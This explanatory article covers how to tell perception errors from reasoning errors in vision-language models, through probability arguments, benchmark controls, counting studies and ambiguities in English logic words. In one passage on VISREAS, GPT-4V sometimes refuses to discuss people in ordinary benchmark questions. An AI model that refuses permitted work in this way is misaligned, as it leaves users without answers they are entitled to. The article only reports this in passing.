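A model may answer a complex question wrongly because it misread the picture, or because it read every fact correctly but combined them badly, and the wrong answer alone does not show which. On some questions, a few misread facts are enough to make a model with flawless logic look as if it were guessing.

### Perfect logic with imperfect sight

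A parity question asks whether an odd number of k statements about a scene are true. Suppose a model reads each fact correctly with probability r, its misreadings are independent, and it makes no errors of logic. Each misread fact reverses the answer, so the answer is right exactly when the number of misread facts is even.

Let D be the probability of an even number of misreadings minus the probability of an odd number. For one fact, D = r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. Each further fact leaves "even" and "odd" alone with probability r and swaps them with probability 1 − r, which multiplies D by 2r − 1. After k facts, D = (2r − 1)ᵏ. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

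accuracy = (1 + (2r − 1)ᵏ) / 2

These are some values, in per cent:

| Accuracy on single facts | Parity of 2 facts | Parity of 5 facts | Parity of 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98 | 95 | 91 |
| 95 | 91 | 80 | 67 |
| 90 | 82 | 66 | 55 |
| 80 | 68 | 54 | 50 |

A model that reasons perfectly but reads only nine facts in ten correctly would score 55% on ten-fact parity questions. Guessing on 500 such questions scores between about 46% and 54% about 95% of the time, so a tester could barely distinguish this model from one that guesses.

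A short "or" is more forgiving. If r is 90%, the accuracy on "A is red or B is red" depends on the scene:

- If both parts are true, the model is right 99% of the time, because it has to misread both to answer "no".
- If one part is true, it is right 91% of the time. It goes wrong only by misreading the true part and reading the false one correctly.
- If neither is true, it is right 81% of the time, because it has to read both correctly.

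If a model judges each fact correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and applies the logic perfectly, its accuracy on a two-part "or" question averages 90.5% over the four combinations of truth values, compared with 82% for the parity of the same two facts. Some of the right answers are lucky, since a model that misreads both parts when only one is true still answers "yes". When every part is false, a single misreading makes the answer wrong, so the model is right only 35% of the time on an "or" with ten false parts.

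Total influence, the average number of facts whose reversal would change the answer, gives a limit for any yes/no question. If all combinations of truth values are equally likely, misreading changes the answer with probability at most

(1 − r) × total influence

The limit comes from reversing the misread facts one at a time. Fact i is misread with probability 1 − r, and reversing it changes the answer with probability Inf_i, so a perfect reasoner's error rate is at most 1 − r times the total influence, which is the sum of the Inf_i. Ten-fact parity has a total influence of 10, so at r = 95% the limit guarantees only 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The average total influence over the question families in Hob-VL, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is only about 4.2. If its scenes come close to the assumption, a perfect reasoner that reads 95% of the facts correctly should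 score at least 79% overall. The models that scored about 50% with thinking off must then have misread at least 12% of the facts or had some other problem as well.

The score on whole questions depends on whether errors on single facts are independent, as well as on the value of r. Suppose a model reads nine pictures in ten perfectly and guesses every fact in the tenth. It gets 95% of single facts right, and it also scores 95% on ten-fact parity, whereas independent errors would give 67%. The average for single facts is therefore not enough to predict the score on whole questions, and the tester needs the model's single-fact answers about the same pictures.

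*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise single facts in about the easiest setting possible, a picture of one plain object on a 9 × 9 grid. Four small generative models, all now old, named the shape correctly 97% to 100% of the time and the colour 76% to 99% of the time, but identified which ninth of the picture the object was in only 42% to 62% of the time. Their errors were also unevenly spread. One model recognised yellow almost perfectly and cyan hardly ever, so its errors in a scene full of cyan objects would be far from independent.

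### Controls and what each isolates

Testers have several ways to find out how much of a low score comes from sight:

| Control | What the tester does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Asks about each atomic fact separately, with the same picture | Reading the picture |
| Description | Replaces the picture with a description in words | Reasoning, if the description is complete |
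| True scene record | Gives the model the exact record as text | Language and logic without sight |
| Matched change | Alters one fact in the same way in a short sentence and in a full description | The cost of the surrounding description |

The first control is most useful when the tester also uses the correct formula to combine the model's single answers, as Gokhale and colleagues did for VQA-LOL. The combined answers were right far more often than the model's direct ones. Poor sight can't explain that difference, since both scores come from the same model and the same pictures. But a question about object D alone also shows the model where to look, unlike a question about ten objects, so the single-fact score may overstate how well the model sees.

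Descriptions have the opposite problem, because they can leave things out. *Lost in Perception* (2026) replaces the pictures in physics and geometry problems with human-written captions and treats the resulting score as an upper bound on reasoning, which is right only if the captions contain every fact the problem needs. A caption that contains little beyond those facts can also make the problem easier. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) gives the tested model's own description to a separate text-only model, which answers from it. If the text-only model fails, the error is attributed to the description. But that model can make its own mistakes, and on a yes/no question it would be right half the time even with a useless description.

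A generated test avoids the problem of missing facts because it has the true record. It also allows a prediction. Let b be the accuracy of the model's own single facts when a program combines them, and c the model's accuracy on the whole question when it gets the true record as text. If misreading and faulty logic are independent, the model answers a yes/no question correctly when both steps succeed or when both fail and the errors cancel:

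expected accuracy = bc + (1 − b)(1 − c)

With b = 90% and c = 80%, the expected accuracy from the picture is 74%. If the model scores 60%, neither control explains the 14-point gap. The model may be able to read each fact and to evaluate the formula, but not to do both at once.

A tester can also make the picture harder to see without changing the record. In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) rendered chess and poker scenes, changing one property at a time, such as blur or the overlap between cards. Two models they examined closely, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, reported too many objects as the blur increased and too few when cards overlapped. Changing the blur or overlap did not change the correct count, so these errors began with sight.

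### Two older studies that removed sight

The models in the next two studies are long out of date, but their designs are still instructive. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, built a system that answers GQA's questions about photographs with a version of first-order logic that uses probabilities. A detector estimates how likely each atomic fact is. If aᵢ is the probability that object i makes the rest of a sentence true, the quantifiers work like this:

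- "every": a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ
- "some": 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ)

When every probability is 0 or 1, these formulas give the ordinary truth values. Otherwise, small uncertainties compound. If three objects each pass with probability 0.9, the probability that every object passes is only 0.73.

Amizadeh and colleagues first gave the system the true scene graphs and the correct program for each question. It scored 96% on GQA's validation questions, and almost all the remaining errors came from mistakes in the graphs or programs. When they replaced the true graphs with a detector's output, the system scored 51.9% on a different set of GQA questions. Both tests used the same logic and correct programs, so they attributed the difference to perception and concluded that GQA mainly tests perception.

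This conclusion holds for a system with the logic built in, but the result doesn't support it for other systems. GQA's generator computed the reference answers from the same graphs and programs, so a sound logic system given them was bound to score close to 100%. That score is little evidence of how hard the logic is for a network that must learn it from examples and work out the structure of the English question.

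Their other results suggest that some networks did have trouble beyond perception. They called a question "easy" if their system answered it correctly from the detector's output, and "hard" if it did not. LXMERT, which used the same detector, got 17.9% of the easy questions wrong, even though the detector's output was enough for exact logic to answer them. It also got 38.4% of the hard questions right. Amizadeh and colleagues credit this to reasoning that makes up for poor perception, but LXMERT could also have guessed from the wording.

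Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024), in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, gave the record to a language model instead of a logic program. They compared Flan-T5, which received the record as text, with BLIP-2, which feeds the picture to Flan-T5 through a vision encoder. They also compared GPT-4 with its vision version, GPT-4V, in the same way. The questions came from CLEVR and from PTR, a dataset about furniture and its parts.

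The text versions generally did better, by about 6 to 7 points on CLEVR and 17 to 18 on PTR, whose objects are visually more complex. However, GPT-4 also beat GPT-4V by about 17 points on CLEVR. The exception to the text versions' lead was counting in CLEVR, where BLIP-2 did better from the picture than Flan-T5 did from the record. Without the picture or the record, the models scored at chance on CLEVR and about two points above chance on PTR, so they had probably not memorised the answers.

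As that exception shows, a text record brings its own difficulties. The prompts listed every object's rotation and coordinates to more than a dozen decimal places, and the model had to find the relevant entries among them. The record also made some questions too easy, because it stated which objects were to the right of which, so the model did not have to work out any spatial relations. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of sight.

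On GQA, Flan-T5 scored 78.7% when given text instead of pictures, and BLIP-2 scored 56.8% with pictures. The logic system of Amizadeh and colleagues had reached 96% with true scene graphs. These figures are only roughly comparable because the samples of questions were probably different. They suggest that sight was the larger problem for these models, but that many errors of language and logic remained even when the model didn't have to interpret pictures.

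### One change, alone and in a full caption

In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) keep the picture in both conditions and vary the amount of text around a fact. Their test, SCoDA, starts from cleaned-up scene graphs of Visual Genome photographs. Each caption contains 2 to 12 parts, which are objects, attributes or relations. Templates turn the parts into a sentence, and a language model makes it more fluent.

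For each part of the full caption, a program substitutes another of the same type, then makes the same substitution in a short sentence about that part alone. If "sofa" becomes "chair" in the full caption, the short pair is a statement that a sofa is present and the same statement about a chair. The model must score the true sentence higher than the false one, so guessing is right 50% of the time. There are 24,600 full captions and 152,200 short ones. Gandhi and colleagues balanced the pairs so that three text-only models scored 48% to 50%. On a sample, people chose correctly about 94% of the time.

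For a caption c with N parts, let s(I, c) be the model's score for image I with that caption, and let c̃ᵢ be the caption with part i replaced. The short sentence about part i is dᵢ, and d̃ᵢ is its altered version. Then

S_full(c) = the share of the N parts for which s(I, c) > s(I, c̃ᵢ)

S_single(c) = the share of the N parts for which s(I, dᵢ) > s(I, d̃ᵢ)

Recognition is the average of S_single over all captions. The integration gap is the share of it that disappears in full captions:

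integration gap = 1 − (average S_full / average S_single)

If a model gets 80% of the short pairs and 76% of the full pairs right, its gap is 5%. A negative gap means the full caption helped.

Gandhi and colleagues tested 15 models. Ten of them, from CLIP to SigLIP 2 in the table, turn the image and the text into separate vectors and compare them. BLIP processes the two together. The last four are generative, and their score is the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The last column gives accuracy on the caption benchmark SugarCREPE. All figures are in per cent:

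| Model | Recognition | Integration gap | SugarCREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 69.5 | 2.28 | 81.0 |
| NegCLIP | 72.8 | 3.02 | 85.0 |
| CE-CLIP | 72.6 | 3.72 | 87.0 |
| FSC-CLIP | 70.8 | 1.14 | 85.7 |
| CLIC | 70.8 | −0.75 | 84.0 |
| CLIP-CAE | 72.0 | 0.60 | 82.7 |
| MACCO | 70.8 | 0.43 | 84.7 |
| Long-CLIP-B | 71.6 | 1.60 | 84.8 |
| PE-CLIP | 75.7 | −1.02 | 88.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 74.2 | 2.86 | 84.4 |
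| BLIP | 80.7 | 0.70 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8 | 0.18 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.4 | 1.55 | 94.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.4 | 1.71 | 93.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 86.1 | 1.75 | 91.3 |

The six models below CLIP-B/32 are versions of it trained to handle composition. All six beat it on SugarCREPE, but for different reasons. CE-CLIP gained the most, about six points, so SugarCREPE scores alone would suggest that it had made the most progress in composition, but its integration gap grew from 2.28% to 3.72%. NegCLIP and MACCO gained about four points each. NegCLIP recognised single parts better and had a wider gap, whereas MACCO improved less at recognition but narrowed the gap.

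CE-CLIP is more accurate than CLIP on both short sentences and full captions, but its gap is wider because it improved more on short sentences. Multiplying each model's recognition score by the share left after the gap gives a full-caption accuracy of about 70% for CE-CLIP and 68% for CLIP. The gap understates the loss in both models, because half of the answers would be right by chance. As a share of accuracy above 50%, CLIP loses about 8% in full captions and CE-CLIP about 12%. The gap can only be interpreted alongside the recognition score, since a model that guessed every time would have a gap of zero.

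Most of the generative models' errors come from recognition. They miss 10% to 14% of the short pairs, and the full caption adds less than two points to that error rate. Their gaps also stay fairly stable as captions get longer, while those of most other models grow.

In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues paired each true caption with four false ones that differed from it in one type of part, and measured how accuracy changed with each additional part. Extra objects made it harder to spot a wrong object, and extra attributes made it harder to spot a wrong attribute. Extra parts of a different type made little difference and sometimes helped. At least in the models that encode text separately, some of this loss may come from how the model encodes the caption rather than how it processes the picture. When a caption had more parts of one type, replacing one of them changed the caption's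 vector less, so the model had a weaker signal to compare with the image.

SCoDA's captions use a small fragment of logic. "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room" is

∃x ∃y (Sofa(x) ∧ DarkBrown(x) ∧ LivingRoom(y) ∧ In(x, y))

and the others likewise consist of "some" and "and". The true and false captions also share every part except the altered one, so a model needs only that part to tell them apart. The integration gap therefore measures how well a fact survives among other facts. It is not a measure of the ability to combine facts, and a model with no gap at all could still fail a parity question.

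### What the strongest models still get wrong

Models much stronger than those in SCoDA still make errors of sight. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with an image. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

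Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Mistakes about a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting made up 23%. A language model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned each cause based on the failed response, the question, the reference answer and any image. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the errors to perception.

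The 73% depends on the mix of questions. More than half had images, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during construction. Both judges were among the models tested, and no human annotators validated the labels. Experiments that varied the amount of thinking provide separate evidence. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking from high to low, the share of groups in which it was right every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions. On vision questions it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If faulty reasoning had caused most of the vision errors, more thinking should have helped more on those questions.

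Even a small error rate matters when a question needs many facts. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If a model read single facts with that accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get 82% on ten-fact parity even with perfect logic. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, so the best models probably read plain rendered shapes more accurately than this.

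### Is counting seeing or reasoning?

Counting is a useful test case because it can go wrong at several stages. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, asked older models to count triangles, squares and circles. GPT-4o got 44% of the counts exactly right when the picture had one type of shape and 23% when it had three. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% to 30%. Guo and colleagues describe this as a failure of "compositional counting". But each type came in quantities of 1 to 20, so pictures with three types had about three times as many shapes on a canvas of the same size. Crowding could explain some or all of the drop. Keeping the total number of shapes constant would have separated the two explanations.

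In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a small model they had trained to count the black stones on a Go board, with white stones as a distraction. They taught its language part to count up to 99 characters in a text, but the training pictures never had more than 49 black stones. The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones. At 50 and above, its accuracy on pictures dropped to zero, although it could still count 99 characters in a text.

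To find the cause, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors. For each point on the board, the probe judged from the vision encoder's output whether a black stone was there. Adding up its judgements gave a "hidden number", N_H. With N_G as the true number and N_P as the model's answer, they defined two errors:

- vision gap = |N_H − N_G|
- language gap = |N_H − N_P|

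The vision gap stayed near zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap rose sharply at 50. The model was also still right more than 70% of the time when judging whether a board with 50 to 99 stones had as many stones as a list had characters, where guessing would give 50%. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the stones and has some representation of their quantity, but fails to connect that quantity with the right number word. They report the same main failure in Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, along with some minor errors of perception.

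The probe shows that the encoder's output contains the position of every stone, but the researchers' program added up the stones, so the result does not show that the encoder counts them. The comparison task is better evidence that the model represents the total, at least roughly.

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, used probes that predict the total directly. They tested four small open VLMs on pictures of one to nine separate objects. Most of the probes recovered the true count well from the language part of the model, often from earlier layers than the model's own answer. Pushing the internal vectors away from the model's answer and towards the true count raised accuracy, whereas pushing them in a random direction lowered it. Because the intervention used the correct answer to choose the direction, it shows that the direction influences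 the model's output, but not that the model could have found the answer by itself.

Kelly and colleagues classify miscounting as an error of visual perception, but by the definitions of Pang and colleagues, much of it may be an error of the language part. In first-order logic, "There are at least three cubes" is a quantified sentence, so a model that correctly identifies every cube and then gives the wrong total has made an error of composition. Reclassifying all the miscounts in *Humanity's First Exam* as errors of composition would lower the share of perception errors from 73% to 50%. The true share is probably between these two figures, because some of the miscounts involved partly hidden objects.

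### Can the two be separated at all?

When a system writes out a scene record and then runs a program on it, perception is complete once the record is written. An end-to-end VLM has no such boundary, because its vision encoder passes vectors to the language model, which may work out that a sphere is blue only when it reaches the word "blue" in the question.

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) separates perception from reasoning by having the model write what it sees before it reasons. The written description counts as correct only if it matches a complete reference description, so even a wrong colour for an object irrelevant to the question counts as a failure of perception. A model that has to write everything down first may also behave differently from one that answers directly.

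Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, instead ask which repair would fix an error. They take the questions a model gets wrong and try two repairs. In the first, a stronger model describes the picture without knowing the question, and the original model answers with the help of this description. In the second, the original model writes the description and the stronger model answers from it. The share of errors the first repair fixes is the perceptual headroom, and the share the second fixes is the reasoning headroom.

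The two shares need not add up to 100%, because some errors may be fixable by either repair and others by neither. Suppose a model describes a sphere as "bluish" and then says it does not match the blue cube. A better description would call the sphere blue, and a better reasoner might accept "bluish" as a match, so it makes little sense to single out either the description or the reasoning as the real cause.

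The balance also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tested four models on 17 benchmarks. On MME, a general benchmark, two Qwen models had more reasoning headroom, Gemma-3-27B had far more perceptual headroom, and Llama 4 Scout had about the same of each. On MathVista, which people usually regard as a test of reasoning, all four had more perceptual headroom. A claim such as "GQA mainly tests perception" is therefore incomplete without the name of the system tested.

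The method may be biased towards attributing errors to perception, however. It uses two stronger models, and for the perceptual repair it tries each description both with and without the picture, so each error gets four attempts at perceptual repair but only two at reasoning repair. With four answer options and independent guesses, four attempts would fix 68% of the errors by luck and two would fix 44%.

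Tests built from logic have an advantage here because their designers can define errors of sight as errors about atomic facts, but the designers still have to decide which facts are atomic. "C has the same colour as E" is a single fact if the generator has a predicate SameColour, and a combination of two facts if it only has predicates for individual colours. If a model correctly identifies a cube and a sphere as blue but answers that their colours don't match, it has made an error of sight under the first choice and one of composition under the second. Asking separately about each object's colour and about the match would at least show where the model first goes wrong.

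## Where English and logic disagree

A generator can evaluate a formula correctly and still mark a sensible answer wrong, because a competent speaker may interpret the English question differently. The table lists seven questions about the five-object scene that can cause this problem. The scene contains, from left to right, a large red cube (A), a small red sphere (B), a small blue cube (C), a large green cylinder (D) and a large blue sphere (E). For the last question only, D is a chair facing the viewer.

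| Question | Computed answer | Another way to understand it | Answer on that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A red or large? | Yes | One or the other, but not both | No |
| Are some of the cubes to the left of D? | Yes | Some, but not all | No |
| Are all the cones red? | Yes | The speaker assumes there are cones | "There are no cones" |
| Is the cube red? | No | The speaker assumes there is one cube | "Which cube?" |
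| Does some sphere have the same colour as every cube? | No | Each cube has a sphere to match it | Yes |
| Are all the cubes not large? | No | Not all the cubes are large | Yes |
| Is E to the left of D? | No | On the chair's own left | Yes |

### "Or" and "some"

The formula for "Is A red or large?" is Red(A) ∨ Large(A), which is true because A is both. If "or" means "not both", the formula is

(Red(A) ∨ Large(A)) ∧ ¬(Red(A) ∧ Large(A))

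and the answer is "no". A model that answers "no" may therefore have understood the question in an ordinary way. Adding "or both" removes the doubt.

CLEVR defines "or" inclusively, but its questions hardly test whether a model has learned that reading or the exclusive one. Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2023), in *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, found that its training questions use "or" only for counting, as in "How many things are blue cubes or small cylinders?". Nothing can be both a blue cube and a small cylinder, so both readings give the same number. To test networks trained on CLEVR, they wrote new yes/no questions such as "Are there spheres that are small or metal?". If every sphere in the picture was both small and metal, they counted neither answer as an error, but took "yes" as a sign of the inclusive reading and "no" as a sign of the exclusive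 one.

"Are some of the cubes to the left of D?" becomes ∃x (Cube(x) ∧ LeftOf(x, D)), which is true because both cubes are to the left of D. But listeners often take "some" to mean "not all". The usual explanation, given in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a speaker who could truthfully have said "all" would have done so. The inference is probably weaker in a question than in a caption that a model has to judge true or false, because the person asking may not know the answer. Using "at least one" avoids the inference in both. It also avoids the plural in "some of the cubes are red", which suggests more than one red cube, although cube A alone makes the formula true.

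The reading a model chooses can depend on how long it thinks. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, gave 47 reasoning models statements without pictures, such as "Some boys play", and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. They changed only the amount of thinking. In 30 of 40 open models, and in GPT-5, more thinking made the "not all" reading of "some" or the "not both" reading of "or" less common. GPT-5's rates fell by 21 and 19 points. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 36% of the time when it had to answer before thinking, 52% after 128 tokens of thinking, and 1% by the end. Two DeepSeek models moved towards "not all" instead.

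A model could therefore score higher on a logic test after thinking for longer, even if it has only switched to the reading that is scored as correct. The effect may be smaller in VQA, where questions are usually about the picture rather than what a speaker believes.

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* avoids this ambiguity. Its 840 image questions ask about "some" only when some objects have the property and others lack it, so the answer is "yes" whether "some" means "at least one" or "some but not all". High scores on the "some" questions therefore do not show which meaning a model uses. The low scores on "all" are easier to interpret. If every cube in a picture is blue, the answer to "Are all cubes in the image blue in color?" is "yes" on any ordinary reading, so the many models that answered "no" were wrong. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* also reports that all ten models almost always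 rejected false "all" statements about mixed groups described in text, but several did noticeably worse when the groups were shown in pictures.

"Some" can also suggest an amount, whereas ∃x Apple(x) is equally true of 2 apples and 100. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 native English speakers, who used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are some apples in the image" for photographs showing 2 to 100 of the objects named. Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, while ratings for "few" and "a few" fell. Ratings for "some" also fell, though less steeply.

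Wong and colleagues tested five VLMs, all now old, in several ways. When asked to rate statements, two LLaVA models accepted "some" however many objects there were, as its logical meaning requires. When asked to choose the most accurate statement from a list, they were less likely to choose "some" as the number of objects rose. So the format of a question can change which meaning of "some" a model appears to use.

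"Many" and "few" have no agreed cut-off, so a program can compute an answer only if its designer chooses a cut-off. Wong and colleagues point out that a quantifier with a fixed range is no longer vague. A test of logic should leave these words out or state the number.

### What a question takes for granted

The formula for "Are all the cones red?" is

∀x (Cone(x) → Red(x))

In logic, the statement "All the cones are blue" is true of a scene with no cones, because there is no cone to make it false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The computed answer to "Are all the cones blue?" is therefore "yes".

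Aristotle's logic assumes that every predicate applies to something. In lectures at Notre Dame, published as *Logic Lectures* (2017), Kurt Gödel explained why modern logic drops this assumption. He thought it very undesirable for the validity of an inference to depend on facts such as whether any American president was born in South Bend. That is a good reason for logicians to accept vacuous truth, but it does not show that an English speaker would answer "yes" when asked whether all members of an empty set have some property.

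The effect on scores can be large. When five-object scenes are drawn at random from three shapes and six colours, 67% of the scenes where "Every cube is red" is true have no cubes. If half of a test's correct answers are "yes", a model that answers "no" whenever there are no cubes, but is otherwise always right, scores only 66%. With ten objects, it scores 78%.

One remedy is to add the missing assumption to the formula. *The generalized quantifiers of natural language are predicatively definable* (2026) defines the "Aristotelian" universal this way, which for the cones gives

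∃x Cone(x) ∧ ∀x (Cone(x) → Red(x))

The computed answer is now "no", but that is also a strange reply because it suggests that there is a cone of some other colour. Discarding scenes without cones is safer. To test the empty case, the designer can ask "Are there any cones that are not red?", to which "no" is a natural answer.

"Is the cube red?" takes for granted that there is exactly one cube. A standard formula makes this part of the claim:

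∃x (Cube(x) ∧ ∀y (Cube(y) → y = x) ∧ Red(x))

The scene has two cubes, so the formula is false, as is the formula for "Is the cube blue?". A person would probably ask which cube, and a model that answers "yes" may be answering only about A, the larger cube. CLEVR's generator discards such questions. A generator could instead keep them and allow the answer "the question does not fit the picture".

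*VISREAS* (Akter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. Its program generated about two million questions from Visual Genome's scene graphs and made some of them invalid by adding an object that did not belong or changing an attribute or relation, such as "left" to "right". The correct answer to these is that the question is problematic. For example, one question asks whether a doll and a bottle are sitting or standing on an armchair, but the picture has no armchair. "Do you see any red bike?" is still valid when the picture has no red bike, because the answer is "no".

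On the spoiled questions, GPT-4V, an early VLM, scored 70.2% and people scored 90.3%. It usually detected a missing object or a wrong attribute but did consistently poorly on wrong relations. On the sound questions, it scored 55.5% and people scored 84.9%. GPT-4V's scores somewhat underestimate its understanding, because it sometimes refused to discuss people and Akter and colleagues counted refusals as wrong.

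Accepting a question's false assumption is a real error, unlike asking "Which cube?". *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) attributes this error partly to training data in which every question is about something present in the picture. In its examples, models trained on such questions described a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter, while a model trained on captions identified the scooter and rejected the question. A generator that discards every question with a false assumption gives fair reference answers, but its questions can't reveal this weakness, and training on them may reinforce it.

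### Two readings of one sentence

"Does some sphere have the same colour as every cube?" can mean either of these:

∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ ∀x (Cube(x) → SameColour(x, y)))

∀x (Cube(x) → ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ SameColour(x, y)))

The first is false of the five objects and the second is true. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) gives the example "A child climbed every tree", which may be about one child or several. English speakers generally prefer the reading that follows word order, but the other is also possible, so a model that answers "yes" may have understood the words and evaluated them correctly.

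A generator can handle many ambiguous sentences by keeping only the scenes where both readings give the same answer. This does not work for testing quantifier order, because only scenes where the two readings give different answers can show whether a model interprets the order correctly. The question itself has to be unambiguous, as in "Is there a single sphere that has the same colour as all of the cubes?".

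"Not" causes similar trouble. "Are all the cubes not large?" can be about either of these:

∀x (Cube(x) → ¬Large(x)), which is false because A is large

¬∀x (Cube(x) → Large(x)), which is true because C is small

"Is every cube not large?" can mean either "Is it true that no cube is large?" or "Is it true that not every cube is large?", each of which has only one meaning. VQA-LOL has questions of this ambiguous form about men and ties. It can also be unclear what "not" applies to, as in "Is D not green or large?" For an object D that is both green and large, the answer is "no" if "not" applies to "green or large" and "yes" if it applies only to "green".

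VLMs can often use a picture to choose between readings of an ambiguous sentence. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) has 700 ambiguous sentences, with a clear paraphrase and a generated image for each of their two or three meanings, 1,503 in all. The model is given a sentence and one image, and picks the paraphrase that fits the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 88.9% of single choices right and every image right for 77.7% of sentences. GPT-5.2 scored 83.4% and 67.1%.

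Two people who saw the images and paraphrases without the ambiguous sentence picked the intended meaning 92.9% of the time. If the remaining 7% reflect faulty images spread randomly across the sentences, even a perfect model would get every image right for only about 85% of the sentences.

Sentences that mix "and" with "or" were among the hardest. In "The girl holds the laptop or the pen and the book", for example, the grouping determines what she may be holding. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the images right for 60% of the sentences in this category and GPT-5.2 for 31%, compared with 11% expected from guessing. LaViSA has no category for quantifier order or the scope of "not".

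LaViSA's scores may also overstate how well models would handle ambiguity in a yes/no test. In LaViSA, the sentence is true of the picture, so the model can rule out any reading that the picture contradicts. In a yes/no test, the sentence may be false on the intended reading, and a model that picks whichever reading fits the picture will answer "yes" too often.

### Whose left?

LeftOf(E, D) is false from the viewer's perspective because E is further right in the picture. But if D is a chair facing the viewer, E is on the chair's own left. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) explains that chairs seem to have a front because a person sitting in one faces that way. The VLM it describes, RoboBrain2.5, tended to answer from the camera's viewpoint, although people often use the object's.

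A model that takes "left of the chair" to mean the chair's own left has understood the question in an ordinary way. Spheres and plain cubes have no front, so questions about rendered shapes are less likely to be ambiguous than questions about photographs of furniture, cars or people. When objects do have a front, the question can include "from the viewer's point of view". *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) found that VLMs often answer inconsistently when the viewpoint is unstated, and it instead supplies a separate answer for each viewpoint.

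### The price of explicit wording

The question "Does every cube have the same colour as some sphere?" has 10 words. Spelling out that the sphere can differ from cube to cube gives a 29-word question that few people would say: "For each cube, taken one at a time, is there at least one sphere, possibly a different one for each cube, that has the same colour as that cube?" A formula with many parts needs many such additions, which make the English very long, as in Hob-VL's prompts. A model may then answer wrongly because it failed to follow the text.

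An easier solution is to state the conventions once, at the start of the prompt: "or" includes both, "some" means at least one, and "left" means left in the picture. The test then measures whether a model can apply stated definitions, which is reasonable to measure but different from understanding ordinary English. Asking the same questions with and without the definitions would separate the two abilities. If a model does well only with the definitions, it can probably do the logic but interprets the questions differently without them.

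### Why a test needs a human baseline

A designer can't tell from a formula how people will understand its English version. A human baseline, the score people reach on the same questions, checks this directly. Many benchmarks lack one, and few describe theirs well. *HumanVQA* audited 101 benchmark reports and found that 49 have a human baseline, 47 give a numerical score, and only one states a time limit.

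Some human baselines also rest on limited evidence. *The BLA Benchmark* (Chen, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2023) tested sentences with passives, "and", or "who" clauses. Three of the paper's co-authors judged 200 sentences of each kind, and their majority vote was right more than 85% of the time. Because they knew what the test was for, they are poor substitutes for ordinary speakers. For VISREAS, Akter and colleagues gave each of 5,000 questions to three paid workers who had passed a qualification test. The workers also rated how complex and well formed the questions were, and could rewrite faulty ones.

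Both studies report majority votes, which hide disagreement. If each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, which is not comparable with a model's score on a single try. A human baseline should give the accuracy of individuals and the share of people who chose each answer, for every type of formula. On "Is A red or large?", a split of 60 to 40 would show that the question needs rewording, even if the majority agrees with the formula.

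Deeply nested questions need particular care because people may understand every word and still lose track of the meaning. Akter and colleagues found that questions became less readable as they chained more relations, and used no more than two in most of theirs. Many people could work out a formula with paper and half an hour but would get it wrong in 20 seconds, so a human baseline should state the time limit and whether people could take notes.

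The pattern of human errors helps identify their cause. If most people give the same "wrong" answer, they probably understand the sentence differently from the designer, and the question or its reference answer should change. If people's answers are split but they agree when given more time, the question was hard to work out. If they stay split, asking each person to choose between two clear paraphrases can show whether they read the sentence differently. A model can still earn credit for a nested question that people get wrong in the time allowed, if people who work through it slowly reach the computed answer.

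## Generated tests compared with fixed datasets

A fixed dataset is a released, finite list of images, questions and answers that stays the same for every model. The main fixed datasets for compositional understanding pair photographs with captions in ordinary English, which avoids the stilted wording that formulas produce, but no program computes their answers. Scene-graph benchmarks such as GQA and COVR fall in between, because they use photographs but a program computes the answers from annotations.

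| | Generated test | Scene-graph benchmark | Photographs with written captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Exact for the formula, though people may read the English differently | Only as good as the annotation | People judge them, and some errors remain |
| Control over what varies | One property can change alone | Limited to what existing photographs show | Writers match the pairs, but other details often change |
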